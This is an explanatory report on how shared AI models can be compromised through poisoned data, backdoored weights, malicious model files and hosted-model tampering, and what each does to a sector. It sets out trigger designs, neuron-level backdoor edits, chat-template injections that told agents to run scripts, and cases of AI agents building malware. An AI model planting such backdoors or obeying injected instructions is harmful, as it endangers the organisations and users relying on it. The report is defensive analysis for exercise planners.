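# Four Ways to Compromise a Shared AI Model, and How Each One Stresses a Sector

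## What is a shared model, and where can it be compromised?

A shared model is an AI model that many organisations use, either by downloading a copy or through a provider's service. Few hospitals, banks or ministries train their own language model. Instead, they use an existing one to work with their documents, customers and code. This saves them a lot of money, but it also means that tampering with the model once can affect everyone who depends on it.

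UK finance gives an idea of how much firms in one sector share AI models. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that 75% of firms already used AI and that a third of all uses came from third parties, up from 17% two years earlier. The top three model suppliers accounted for 44% of all the model suppliers that firms reported. This is only a rough guide to how many firms one compromise would hit, because two customers of the same supplier may run different models. The figure is also two years old. The Bank planned a new survey for 2026, and members of its AI consortium are studying concentration risk from third-party model providers.

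Regulators and firms prepare for disruptions that affect many organisations at once by running sector exercises, in which those organisations and their authorities rehearse their response to a fictional disruption. To include a compromised model in an exercise, a planner has to know where the tampering happens and what the players would see. The easiest way to understand this is to follow a real model from its raw data to its users. Apertus 1.5 was released in July 2026 by two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), which report no tampering. It is a useful example because they also published its data, code and recipes, which most developers don't do, so every stage is visible.

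### From web pages to weights

A language model's weights are the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Apertus 1.5 comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Training sets the weights using trillions of text fragments. The model predicts the next fragment of a text, and the training software adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct fragment more likely.

In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) started from the previous Apertus and trained the smaller model on about 4 trillion further tokens (fragments of text, image or sound) and the larger one on about 2 trillion. Two collections of filtered web pages supplied roughly two thirds of the text in the early stages. Many image collections contained only web addresses, so the team had to fetch each picture from its original site. A blocklist meant to protect the supercomputing centre's network rejected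 fewer than 0.01% of the candidates in the first production run. To screen the content of the pictures, the team mostly relied on whatever filtering the datasets' publishers had done.

The next stage is fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on new data. Apertus's fine-tuning data contained about 3.7 million examples. Some of the answers came from other developers' open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download and run.

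A later stage used preference data, which are judgements of which answers are better. For the 70B model, a pool of 24 models answered a set of prompts, and a large model from the Qwen family scored each answer. The best and worst answers to each prompt were then paired, giving 245,898 pairs. This is very little data compared with 2 trillion tokens, but it had a large effect. On a test of requests that resemble harmful ones, the share that the 70B model refused rose from 24.7% to 67.6%. Anyone who could steer this stage could therefore strongly influence the model's behaviour.

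### From file to user

Training produces a set of numbers in a computer's memory. To share them, the developer saves them to a model file (serialising), and the user's software must load that file into memory (deserialising) before the model can run. The 70B model takes up about 132 gigabytes.

A model also needs code to turn its weights into answers, and Microsoft points out that an attacker can tamper with either the weights or the code. Some file formats can also carry code. The download page for a smaller related model, Swiss AI's *Apertus-v1.1-4B*, is tagged safetensors, a format that stores numbers and no programs. But a safe file format doesn't protect the separate code needed to run a model. According to Swiss AI's model card, *Apertus v1.5 8B*, running the model at its release also required modified versions of standard software libraries, which the developers supplied.

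The file then goes to a model hub, a public site where people upload and download models. Apertus is on Hugging Face, where downloaders accept the terms of use and leave a username and email address so the developers can reach them with updates. They can then run their own copy unchanged, fine-tune it for their own task, or attach an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour. Swiss AI advises them to download new weights every six months, but nothing requires them to.

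Ibrahim (2026), in *has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reported four million downloads of Apertus in the first year. The project's community lead knew of at least 70 outside deployments and more than a hundred derived versions. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) names two users, both of which run the model in-house. The canton of Ticino translates sensitive government documents with it, and the Basel news site Bajour uses it to prepare local political news. So even for a model this open, nobody has a full list of who runs it.

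Other users never handle the model file, because they reach a hosted model over the network while it runs on a provider's machines. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) announced a chat site and a developer platform for Apertus 1.5 on the day of its release, and CSCS is launching its own service for Swiss academics. Xu and colleagues timed the 70B model at five providers and on their own servers, and found that replies of the same length took between 1.9 and 4.3 seconds. They couldn't establish whether the answers were equally good, because most of their tests needed a kind of access that several providers don't offer. An ordinary customer has little chance of checking this from outside if the people who built the model struggle to do so. Security tools face the same problem. Microsoft's scanner for hidden behaviour, for example, needs the model files.

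### Four points of tampering

A compromise vector is the point at which an attacker tampers with a shared model. The path from data to use has four.

| Compromise vector | Where on the path | What the attacker must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training or preference data | Collection of web data, fine-tuning examples or preference judgements | Publish material that the developer will collect, or alter private datasets from inside |
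| Trojan in the weights | During training, or in any copy afterwards | Change the weights and get others to use the changed copy |
| Malicious code in the model file | Saving, upload or download | Put a file of their own making in front of users |
| Alteration of a hosted model | The provider's servers | Break into the systems that run the model, or work there |

Poisoning web data requires the least of an attacker. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes that when a dataset is a list of web addresses, someone may be able to buy some of the domains and replace their content. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, warns that the opportunities grow as developers scrape more of the web. But Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, point out that an outsider can't be sure the material will survive filtering or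 have the intended effect. They think an attack on fine-tuning or preference data usually takes an insider, since most of that data is private, though outsiders could tamper with preference data by submitting ratings as ordinary users. The need for an insider also depends on the developer. Apertus's preference prompts came from a public collection, so someone able to alter that collection would not have needed access to the team.

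Anyone can download an open-weight model and retrain it, so editing one requires no break-in. Getting other people to use the altered copy is harder. The attacker can release it under a new name or, with write access, put it on the official page. An attacker who puts malicious code in a model file must also get people to use the file. With a hosted model, the attacker needs access to the systems behind the service, not just a customer account. Banerjee, writing separately, notes that someone with that access can swap in other weights and so bypass every precaution that protected the data.

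An attacker can plant the same backdoor through different points of entry. A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour in a model's weights that appears only when the input meets a condition the attacker chose, called the trigger. *Malice in Agentland* (2025), a study of backdoors in AI agents, examines a developer who unknowingly fine-tunes on poisoned examples, and another who downloads a model that already contains a backdoor and fine-tunes it on their own data. Either developer can end up with a model that has the same link between a trigger and a malicious action. Someone who swapped the model at a provider could also deliver the backdoor to customers who never downloaded anything.

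The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) puts poisoned data, edited weights and malicious adapters in one group of threats, and weaknesses of file formats in another. This grouping makes sense for someone inspecting a model, because malicious code in a file may attack the computer while the model's answers stay normal. For someone repairing a model, the route of attack matters more. If an attacker edited the finished weights, the developer can go back to a copy from before the edit. If the training data was poisoned, retraining on it may bring the backdoor back.

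### Reach, loudness, time to detect, remediation

These four measures make up a vector's stress profile, that is, the kind of strain it would put on a sector.

Reach is the number and share of organisations, and of their tasks, that a compromise affects. It can be much smaller than the number of users. Banerjee describes a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code when it reads one obscure variable name, which would affect only codebases containing that name. A backdoor triggered by every American codebase would reach far more, but Banerjee thinks it quite plausible that someone would catch it in testing before release. An attacker who wants wider reach therefore runs a greater risk of discovery.

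The loudness of a compromise is how readily it produces signs that existing monitoring, staff or users would notice. Malicious code that contacts an outside server may set off the same alarms as any other malware, while a translation model that gets one surname wrong doesn't set off any.

Time to detect runs from the compromised model's first use to its recognition as compromised. It has three parts:

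- **Dormancy.** Nothing abnormal happens, because no input has met the trigger. Ordinary tests come back clean.
- **Unnoticed activity.** The model is already doing harm and nobody has seen it.
- **Noticed but unexplained activity.** People can see that something is off and don't yet know why.

Across a sector these can overlap. One bank may be chasing a strange result while the same backdoor still lies dormant at another.

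The period when activity has been noticed but not explained is easy to underrate, and Apertus provides a harmless example. The 1.5 models sometimes claim that another company made them, particularly in less common languages, which the previous version did not do. Xu and colleagues searched the data from the later training stages and found nothing that conveyed another provider's identity. They suspect that the trait came from text written by other models, either on the web or in published reasoning examples, but had not confirmed this three months after the release. They did explain another problem. A late training stage damaged the 70B model's mathematics, so the team left it out, and only after the release did they trace the fault to mismatched settings for the tokenizer, the component that splits text into fragments. The team had all its own datasets, code and intermediate models to work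 with. A hospital that gets odd answers from a hosted model has far less information, and would sensibly suspect a bug, a bad update or its own mistake before an attacker.

Remediation means stopping the harm, restoring a trustworthy service and repairing what the compromise left behind. The repair can take far longer than the other two steps. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding model in 2028 that slips subtle flaws into American software for nine months before its developer finds out. The developer could withdraw the model quickly, but the code it wrote would still be running in banks and government agencies. In the scenario, the code's owners end up rewriting years of work because they can't tell which code is safe. Banerjee's own argument suggests that such an active backdoor might well be found sooner, but the amount of repair needed would still grow with every week of use.

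### Why this is not an outage

Security specialists distinguish availability, which means that a system works when people need it, from integrity, which means that nobody has secretly altered it. Banerjee and Aarne argue that market incentives protect availability fairly well, since an outage immediately costs the provider revenue, but that integrity gets too little attention. The two can overlap. NIST also lists data poisoning as a way to disrupt a model's availability, so some compromises will look like outages, though the more troublesome ones won't.

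If Ticino's translation service fails, staff find out with the next document and want to know when the service will be back. Last week's translations are still good. If the service instead keeps running but mistranslates certain passages, documents continue to arrive and read well. Once somebody suspects a problem, last week's translations are in doubt too, and an official must first decide, on partial evidence, whether to trust the service at all, knowing that switching it off would cause an outage.

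A second supplier is a common safeguard against outages, but it helps less against a backdoored model. If one host of Apertus goes down, its customers can move to another. If the backdoor is in the published weights, moving doesn't help, because every host that runs them serves the same backdoor. Moving does help when the attacker altered the model at a single provider, but in the first hours customers can't tell which of the two has happened.

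## What happens when a model file carries malicious code?

Malicious code in a model file can steal passwords from the computer that loads the model, or let an attacker into that computer. Security teams already have tools and routines for this kind of damage, but a model file is an unfamiliar source of it. The download may contain a program as well as the very large set of numbers that people think of as the model.

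### Why loading a model can run a program

Most people who build with AI models use the programming language Python, which has a built-in way of saving objects to a file, called pickle. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python carries them out when it loads the file. Some of these instructions fetch and call a function, because a complicated object may need its own function to rebuild it. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *PICKLEBALL* that a pickle file can call practically any function Python can reach. An attacker can therefore write a file that runs commands on the computer as it loads, before anyone has typed a question.

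Security researchers have warned about this for over a decade, but pickle spread anyway because it is convenient and because PyTorch, the main software for building models, uses it. In September 2022 Hugging Face released safetensors, an alternative format that solves the problem for the weights themselves by storing only numbers. It has passed independent security audits.

But a model needs other files too, and in 2026 attackers used several of them. The simplest is a loader script, a program that the model's page tells users to run. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a fake version of Privacy Filter, a model from OpenAI. The attackers copied the real model's description almost word for word and added an instruction to run their script. The script displayed fake training output while it downloaded a password-stealing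 program for Windows. It took commands from an outside web page, so the attackers could change what it did without changing the files on Hugging Face.

Attackers can also hide code in the model's own Python files. When the standard libraries don't support a model's design, the developer supplies extra code, which the library runs if the user switches on an option. Honest developers often ask users to do this. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises a malicious example that the security firm JFrog reported on 24 November. An account posted a fake version of a small Llama model, whose extra code stole credentials from any machine that loaded it. JFrog concluded that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the model. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent's test triggered the code, which published the agent's keys and database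 password.

The least obvious place for malicious code in a model file is the chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. People who run models on their own computers often use GGUF, a format that packs the weights and settings, including the chat template, into one file. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* found that nearly all GGUF models have a chat template. Software such as llama.cpp runs the template in a restricted environment, which should keep it from taking over the computer directly. But the template can still add instructions that the user never sees in the chat window. Models in the safetensors format also have chat templates, stored in a separate file, so changing format doesn't prevent this.

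Pillar Security demonstrated this trick in July 2025. Sixteen months later, Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reported real attacks that used it. Düzgün, who publishes through a security project called Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones from two accounts:

- Three came from an account called timdedid. If the user's message contained "What is", the template added a fake system instruction telling an AI agent to download and run a script. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.
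- Two came from an account called Mir2k. The attacker had added a Windows trojan to the end of the model file, in a part that the loading software never reads. The template told the model to start every answer with a command that would unpack and run the trojan. Safetensors would have prevented the first half of this, because its loader refuses files with extra data at the end.

ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) points out that none of the five infects a computer just by loading. The Mir2k attack needs a person to copy and run the command, and the timdedid attack needs an agent that obeys the instruction and has permission to run commands. A malicious pickle can run its code as soon as it is loaded, without either.

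### How common are the unsafe formats?

In March 2025 Kellas and colleagues looked at 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. About 44.9% contained a pickle model, and 21% contained only pickle models. The pickle-only group included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models and more than 500 from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel. Users downloaded pickle-only repositories over 400 million times a month. Repositories with both pickle and safetensors versions had another 1.7 billion downloads, though many of those users may have loaded the safetensors version.

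These figures are now 20 months old, and the hub has grown from about 1.8 million models to 3.27 million public repositories. Of those, 226,310 contain GGUF files, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026). The share of pickle files may have changed substantially since then. Even if it has fallen, old models stay online and organisations keep using them.

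An organisation can make pickle files safer to load by restricting which functions they can call. PyTorch has allowed only a short list of functions by default since November 2024. This restriction would have blocked the pickle files in the JFrog case, but it also blocks some harmless models. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories and found that 219 (15.4%) contained a model that the restricted loader rejects. Some library maintainers have turned the protection off to keep such models working.

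Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, a tool that analyzes a library's source code to find which functions its models need, and allows only those. In their tests, it blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless ones, which is clearly better than the alternatives they tried. But a team with a deadline would be tempted to switch this protection off as well, because a fifth of the harmless models didn't load.

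### How far did the files spread, and for how long?

| Case in 2026 | Downloads counted | Time available on Hugging Face | Known victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Privacy Filter, May (HiddenLayer) | About 244,000, probably inflated | Under 18 hours when it topped the trending list | No count |
| Credential stealer built by an AI agent, November (JFrog) | No count | Less than a day | None |
| Five GGUF models, November (Düzgün) | 2,428 by 27 November | About four to seven days | No count |

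The download counts are a poor measure of reach. HiddenLayer thinks the attackers almost certainly inflated the figure for the fake Privacy Filter to make it look trustworthy. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that fit one of two automatic patterns. The GGUF count of 2,428 downloads is more believable, but Düzgün calls them "victims" in the headline and notes in the article that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, adds that nobody knows how many computers the malware infected. The number could be very small, because somebody also had to run the command.

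The risk also depends on who would download these files. The five GGUF models were advertised as "uncensored", meaning that someone had removed their tendency to refuse requests. A hospital is unlikely to choose one for its patient records, although a single curious developer with access to the hospital's network could still cause trouble by downloading one. To reach much of a sector at once, an attacker would have more success altering a model that organisations already use, which requires access to the model developer's account or to the hub. Someone broke into Hugging Face's internal systems in July 2026, but Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that the company had seen no evidence of tampering with public models.

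The fake Privacy Filter was probably removed sooner because it was popular. HiddenLayer found six more repositories from another account with almost the same loader script. They dated from 24 April, 13 days before its report, and had never topped the trending list. Getting many downloads quickly makes a malicious repository visible, so a less popular one may stay up longer.

The Mir2k attacker gained time differently, by putting the two models online on 22 and 24 November with the trojan but harmless templates, then replacing the templates with malicious ones on 26 November. Anyone who tried the models in the meantime would have seen them work normally. People who downloaded them early still have the trojan on their disks, but not the command that starts it. A firm that approved one of the models on 25 November and downloaded it again on the 27th would have installed something it had never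 checked. Cornelißen therefore recommends recording a fingerprint (a hash) of the approved file and distributing exactly that file within the organisation. The fingerprint proves only that the file hasn't changed, so the original check still has to be good.

Taking a model off the hub doesn't end its spread either. The count for the five GGUF models rose to 2,807 before Hugging Face disabled them, according to Faisal. On 29 November Cornelißen found an identical copy of one timdedid file, with 173 downloads, still available on Ollama, another site for sharing models. Copies on users' machines and in company archives stay there until somebody looks for them.

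How easily an organisation can detect these attacks depends on what it monitors. The Mir2k models printed a strange command at the top of every answer, which a careful user would notice but a trusting one might run. Once running, the trojan stole browser passwords and mined cryptocurrency whenever the computer was idle. The fake Privacy Filter ran its commands in a hidden window and tried to disable Windows' security logging, but it still had to send the stolen data to an outside server, which network records could reveal. The malware in the JFrog case was harder to spot this way because it sent stolen data to a repository on Hugging Face, which a server that downloads models contacts all the time. ThreatRoundup suggests letting such servers download from Hugging Face but not upload to it.

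### Why one scan found 352,000 problems and another found five

In 2025 the security firm Protect AI, whose scanner checks models on Hugging Face, reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues. Düzgün searched the hub a year later, when it was larger, and found five malicious models. The figures differ so much because Protect AI counted unsafe or suspicious issues while Düzgün counted malicious models, not because Hugging Face became that much safer.

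Protect AI counted issues, of which one model can have several, and included files that were only suspicious. Kellas and colleagues explain that scanners like Protect AI's look for functions on a list of dangerous ones, so they also flag harmless models that call those functions for a good reason. Düzgün counted repositories, and only those where the attack was clear from the files.

The scans also covered different material. Düzgün's search covered 572,184 chat templates and the hidden space at the end of GGUF files, so its result doesn't show how many malicious pickles or loader scripts exist. It also included only the files available on one day. The fake Privacy Filter had been gone for six months by then, and Hugging Face had disabled JFrog's 13 repositories two days earlier. Outside scans cannot cover private repositories or the copies that companies keep internally.

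Scanners also miss malicious files. Kellas and colleagues built two malicious models that got past two leading scanners. Antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert on the live Mir2k and timdedid files, and Hugging Face gave no warning about the second model in the JFrog case. The hub's antivirus check also skips very large files, and many models are that large. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that a file is safe, and an alert is only a reason to inspect the file further.

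Neither number gives the chance that an organisation's next download is malicious. Five in 3.27 million is about one in 650,000, but that rate would apply only if people picked models at random. They tend to pick ones that look popular, and for part of a day in May the most prominent model on Hugging Face was malware.

### LiteLLM, a case with a clock

None of the model cases has a minute-by-minute record, but an attack on LiteLLM, a closely related software library, does. Applications use LiteLLM to send requests to models from many providers, and developers download it roughly three million times a day from PyPI, the public index of Python packages. On 24 March 2026 attackers uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, under the project's real name, so users who asked for the latest LiteLLM got the malware automatically, without having to mistake a lookalike package for the real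 one. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) put the downloads of a compromised version at over 40,000.

Published accounts disagree about how long the packages were available. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they went live at 10:39 UTC and PyPI quarantined them about 40 minutes later. Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON*, which repeats an account by the security firm Snyk, says the quarantine came at about 13:38, three hours after the upload. LiteLLM also warned everyone who had installed the library between 10:39 and 16:00. This window is consistent with either account, because Dholakia and Jaff explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that the packages had been deleted by 16:00, some time after the quarantine.

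The 40-minute and three-hour figures can't both be right. At three million downloads a day, users would fetch about 83,000 copies in 40 minutes and 375,000 in three hours. The reported 40,000 copies fit the shorter time better, but this is weak evidence because many users pin an older version and would not have received the new one.

The longest window is the sensible choice for an organisation checking its own machines. LiteLLM's page included scripts, written by volunteers, that search a company's automated software builds for the bad versions, but as published they covered only builds that started between 08:00 and 12:44. A company that ran them unchanged could have missed an afternoon installation and concluded that it was safe.

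The discovery owed a lot to luck. According to a timeline published by FutureSearch, whose researcher Callum McMahon found the malware, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM version 1.82.8 at 10:52. Six minutes later, a plugin in McMahon's code editor fetched it because the plugin depended on LiteLLM. At 11:09 the laptop had to restart, with 11,000 processes running.

A mistake by the attackers caused the crash. Version 1.82.8 contained a file that Python runs every time it starts. FutureSearch explains that this file launched the malware in a second copy of Python, which ran the same file and launched a third copy, and so on until the machine froze. The restart interrupted the malware while it was trying to install itself permanently. Without the bug, the malware would have copied the laptop's passwords and keys in the background and left the attackers a way to get back in.

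Version 1.82.7, which carried the same malware without the faulty startup file, gives some idea of how that would have gone. It was online for 13 minutes before the version with the faulty file appeared, and that second version led to the discovery. Thirteen minutes is too short to prove much, but an exercise planner shouldn't treat LiteLLM's quick detection as typical. A fictional attack with better-written malware could plausibly run for days.

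### What the repair involves

The model is easier to repair than the computer that ran the code and everything that computer could reach. Malware in the file leaves the weights intact, so an organisation can download the original model again from its developer. Düzgün also published a tool that removes the hidden data from a GGUF file without changing the weights.

Responders first have to isolate the machine without destroying evidence. ThreatRoundup tells people who downloaded the GGUF models to delete them, which is reasonable advice for someone at home. Cornelißen advises companies to take the file out of use but keep it until they know whether investigators need it. Cornelißen also warns against ending the trojan's process, because the trojan marks itself as essential to Windows and stopping it crashes the computer.

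The organisation next has to replace the stolen credentials, possibly many of them. HiddenLayer lists browser passwords, the keys that give access to servers and cloud services, and session cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in. A thief with a valid session cookie may not need the password or the second login step, so staff have to end their open sessions as well as change their passwords. They have to do both from a clean device, because malware on the infected machine can steal the new passwords too. In Europe the organisation also has to find out quickly whether data protection law requires it to report the incident.

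A machine that has run the malicious code needs rebuilding. In an earlier version of its advisory, HiddenLayer told users to run a full antivirus scan and look for further signs of compromise. By 8 May it was telling them to wipe the machine and reinstall everything. This takes much longer, but a scan may miss changes made by malware that had full control of the computer. A hospital or bank that uses the machine for daily work also has to keep that work going during the rebuild.

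The hardest step is finding out where the attackers have used the stolen access. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the LiteLLM attack itself to an access token stolen earlier, and Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* explains how the attackers got it. LiteLLM checked its code with a security scanner called Trivy and always used the latest version. On 19 March the attackers released a malicious version of Trivy. When LiteLLM ran it, the scanner copied LiteLLM's token for publishing new releases.

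Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) describes how the same attackers moved from project to project. Between 20 and 22 March they spread malware through more than 40 JavaScript packages, using publishing tokens stolen from developers. They compromised tools made by the security company Checkmarx on 23 March, LiteLLM on 24 March, and the telephone software package Telnyx on 27 March. Within eight days, one theft had led to attacks on the users of several unrelated products.

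This is why Datadog Security Labs warn that removing the bad package isn't enough. They advise responders to find every machine that installed it and assume the malware ran unless they can show otherwise. Responders should then list the credentials each machine could reach and replace them, starting with those that can publish software or change shared systems. If an affected machine helped build software for others, somebody has to check everything it has released since.

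A sector can't deal with this kind of attack one organisation at a time. Suppose a bank's software supplier loads a malicious model, and the code inside steals the supplier's publishing token. The attackers can then send malware to every bank that uses the supplier's product, including banks that have never downloaded a model. Those banks depend on the supplier to notice the theft and warn them, which won't happen if the supplier only deletes the model file.

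Repairs also don't always hold. LiteLLM released a clean version on 30 March, six days after the attack, from a rebuilt release system with stronger checks. On 21 October attackers got into that system as well. LiteLLM later said the system had built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-made package of the software, had been safe in March, but this time the malware also went out through the container registries, with a signature from LiteLLM's pipeline. The company posted updates throughout the day, but its investigators later found some of them wrong or incomplete. It published the definitive account two days later, so customers had to decide what to shut down before they had reliable facts.

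## What is a trojan in a model's weights?

A trojan in a model's weights changes how the model answers. The harm comes from what the model writes when someone later uses it, so the model file needs no malicious program. An attacker takes a finished model, alters some of its numbers or adds an adapter, and passes the result on as an ordinary model. The file can use the safetensors format and pass an antivirus scan because it contains only numbers.

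### A rule with a condition

A backdoor works like an if-then rule, with the trigger as the condition. The rule exists only in the way the weights turn an input into an answer, so nobody can find it written down in the file.

In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada, who works at the security company AISLE, used adapters to put the same backdoor into five open-weight models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM. All five repaired faulty code correctly. When the code came from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, they also added one line. That line only printed a harmless message, but an attacker could try to train a model to add a security hole instead.

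The trigger largely determines who is affected and when. A word trigger is a fixed piece of text, such as a customer's name or an error message. The attacker can wait for it to appear, or send it in an email that the model will read.

A date trigger reacts to dates in the text a model reads, since a language model has no clock. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, gives the example of an agent that misbehaves once 1 January 2027 appears in its terminal. A date trigger could make copies of a model at many organisations misbehave on the same day, after months of working normally.

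A topic trigger depends on what the input is about. Mada's models recognised kernel code from its file paths and style, and their backdoor did not activate on code from other operating systems. According to Mada, topic triggers are harder to train because the model may learn the wrong cue, but defenders have no fixed phrase to search for. Topic triggers also affect users according to the work they do. A backdoor tied to drug doses could affect every hospital that uses the model and stay inactive at every bank.

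### Why a backdoored model can still score well

Researchers judge a backdoor by its attack success rate, which is how often the trigger produces the attacker's behaviour, and by how well the model does its normal work without the trigger. An attacker wants both to be high, and they often are, because they concern different inputs. Mada trained on examples with and without the trigger, so the models learned the attacker's behaviour along with the normal behaviour. Zeng and colleagues instead changed a few neurons, small computing units inside the model, that contribute almost nothing to ordinary answers.

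Mada's five models added the extra line on all 613 kernel prompts and on none of the 328 others, and still fixed the original bug every time. These results are impressive, but the 463 kernel prompts that tested files not seen in training covered only four files. The 328 other prompts are also too few to rule out rare mistakes. A model that wrongly added the line on one ordinary prompt in 110 would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes in 328 prompts.

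Zeng and colleagues compared a 27-billion-weight Qwen model with two backdoored versions of it. On the 2026 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the original solved 65.8% of problems per attempt and the backdoored versions solved 65.4% and 65.8%. On Terminal-Bench, a test of agent tasks, the original completed 41 of 88 tasks (46.6%) and each backdoored version completed 37 (42.0%). Each model tried each task once, so chance could explain the difference. A customer who had only a backdoored version would not have the original's score for comparison.

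An attack's reported success rate depends heavily on how the researchers counted. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026) reports rates of 51% to 99.5% for tuned edits to Qwen and Gemma models, depending on the setup. Zeng and colleagues got these figures from recorded sessions, by checking whether the edited model predicted each fragment of the command when given the fragments before it. When a smaller model, Nemotron-Terminal-8B, generated text freely, the command appeared in about 99% of triggered sessions. In one setup it also appeared in 0.14% of sessions without the trigger. At that rate, 100,000 sessions a day across a sector would produce 140 stray commands, and somebody would probably notice.

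*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Zhang, 2026) reports a success rate of roughly 92% for a backdoor that arrived through training data. According to 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), the researchers ran each triggered prompt 32 times and counted a success if the command appeared even once. The 92% therefore doesn't measure the chance that an agent misbehaves on a given run. An average chance of only 8% per run could produce that result, though the true figure may be much higher.

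### Why ordinary testing misses it

A test can reveal a backdoor only if it contains the trigger. Suppose a random test prompt contains the trigger with probability q. The chance that it doesn't is 1 − q, so the chance that n independent prompts all miss it is (1 − q)^n. The chance that at least one of them meets the trigger is therefore:

1 − (1 − q)^n

If one prompt in a million contains the trigger and a hospital runs 10,000 tests, the chance is about 1%.

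| Share of prompts with the trigger | Chance that 10,000 tests meet it | Chance that 1,000,000 tests meet it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.0% | 63% |

The last column also applies to ordinary use. If a sector sent the model a million requests a day, it would have a 63% chance of setting off the rarest of these backdoors on the first day, even though each organisation's own tests would almost certainly have missed it. Testers would need about three million prompts to have a 95% chance of setting it off.

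Someone who encounters the trigger may not notice the result. In Mada's experiment, the extra line was a few lines into the function, next to a correct repair. A reviewer who checked only whether the bug was fixed would have approved the code.

The calculation also assumes that test prompts resemble real work, and often they don't. A general benchmark may contain no kernel code, while a company that maintains the kernel would set off Mada's trigger with its first request. Mada therefore recommends testing a model in the setting where it will be used, including the contexts an attacker would most want to target. This should help against topic triggers, but it is much less effective when the trigger is an arbitrary word, and a date trigger won't activate unless the testers think to put the right date in the prompt.

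Whether a trojan activates can also depend on the hardware. CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) describes weights that stayed dormant on an NVIDIA chip but ran a command on an Apple computer. CertiK had trained the model so that slight differences in how the two kinds of hardware round numbers determined whether the command ran. A firm that tested such a model on NVIDIA servers and then put it on employees' Apple laptops could miss the behaviour. CertiK advises auditing a model on the hardware where it will run.

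### What a backdoor cost in 2026

In July 2026, TechNews reported in *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* that Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, had poisoned an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100. Antipov (2026) adds in *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* that ten training examples were enough to make the model regularly write code with a serious vulnerability. Paxton-Fear found larger models easier to change than small ones.

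This experiment is good evidence about cost but weaker evidence about stealth. Antipov mentions no trigger, and the vulnerable code kept appearing with new prompts and in unfamiliar subject areas. A model that writes vulnerable code this often is easier to catch than one that does so only when the prompt contains a rare word, provided someone checks the code for security holes.

Mada's backdoors did have a narrow trigger, and they cost a similar amount, about $30 of computing. Training took from 14 minutes to a few hours, and the largest of the five models has 117 billion weights. *Backdooring Open-Weight AI Models* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the security company ProjectDiscovery as saying that the work cost almost nothing. The company needed only an open model, a public dataset and a rented graphics chip.

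The November study by Zeng and colleagues reduced the work further by adjusting only the chosen neurons. They edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer of Nemotron-Terminal-8B. With 23 example sessions, the edited model produced the command in at least 98.8% of triggered tests. The same number of examples gave a success rate of 51% on Qwen, but about 2,400 examples raised it to 83.7%.

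Trodet (2025), in *LLM Poisoning [1/3]*, had already described backdoors made with similarly tiny changes to the weights. The Microsoft work stands out because Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found the central technique on its own in February 2026. The researchers then spent months formalising it, testing it on other models and developing defences. An attacker may soon need less expertise as well as less money.

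These prices exclude the cost of getting a bank or a hospital to install the altered model, which is probably the larger expense for anyone who wants to reach a whole sector. The experiments also used simple payloads, such as a printed message or a short command. Training a model to reliably produce a subtle flaw that survives expert review may be harder.

### When the model can run commands

A chatbot with a backdoor can give a bad answer, but a person still decides whether to act on it. An agent's output can take effect immediately, because the surrounding software extracts any command from the model's text and runs it with the agent's permissions.

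A change to seven neurons can do a lot of damage. In the method of Zeng and colleagues, each edited neuron contributes about one fragment of text, so the hidden command has to be short, but it can fetch and start a much larger program from the attacker's server. If the agent can read passwords and reach the internet, the attacker gets roughly the same access as the person the agent works for.

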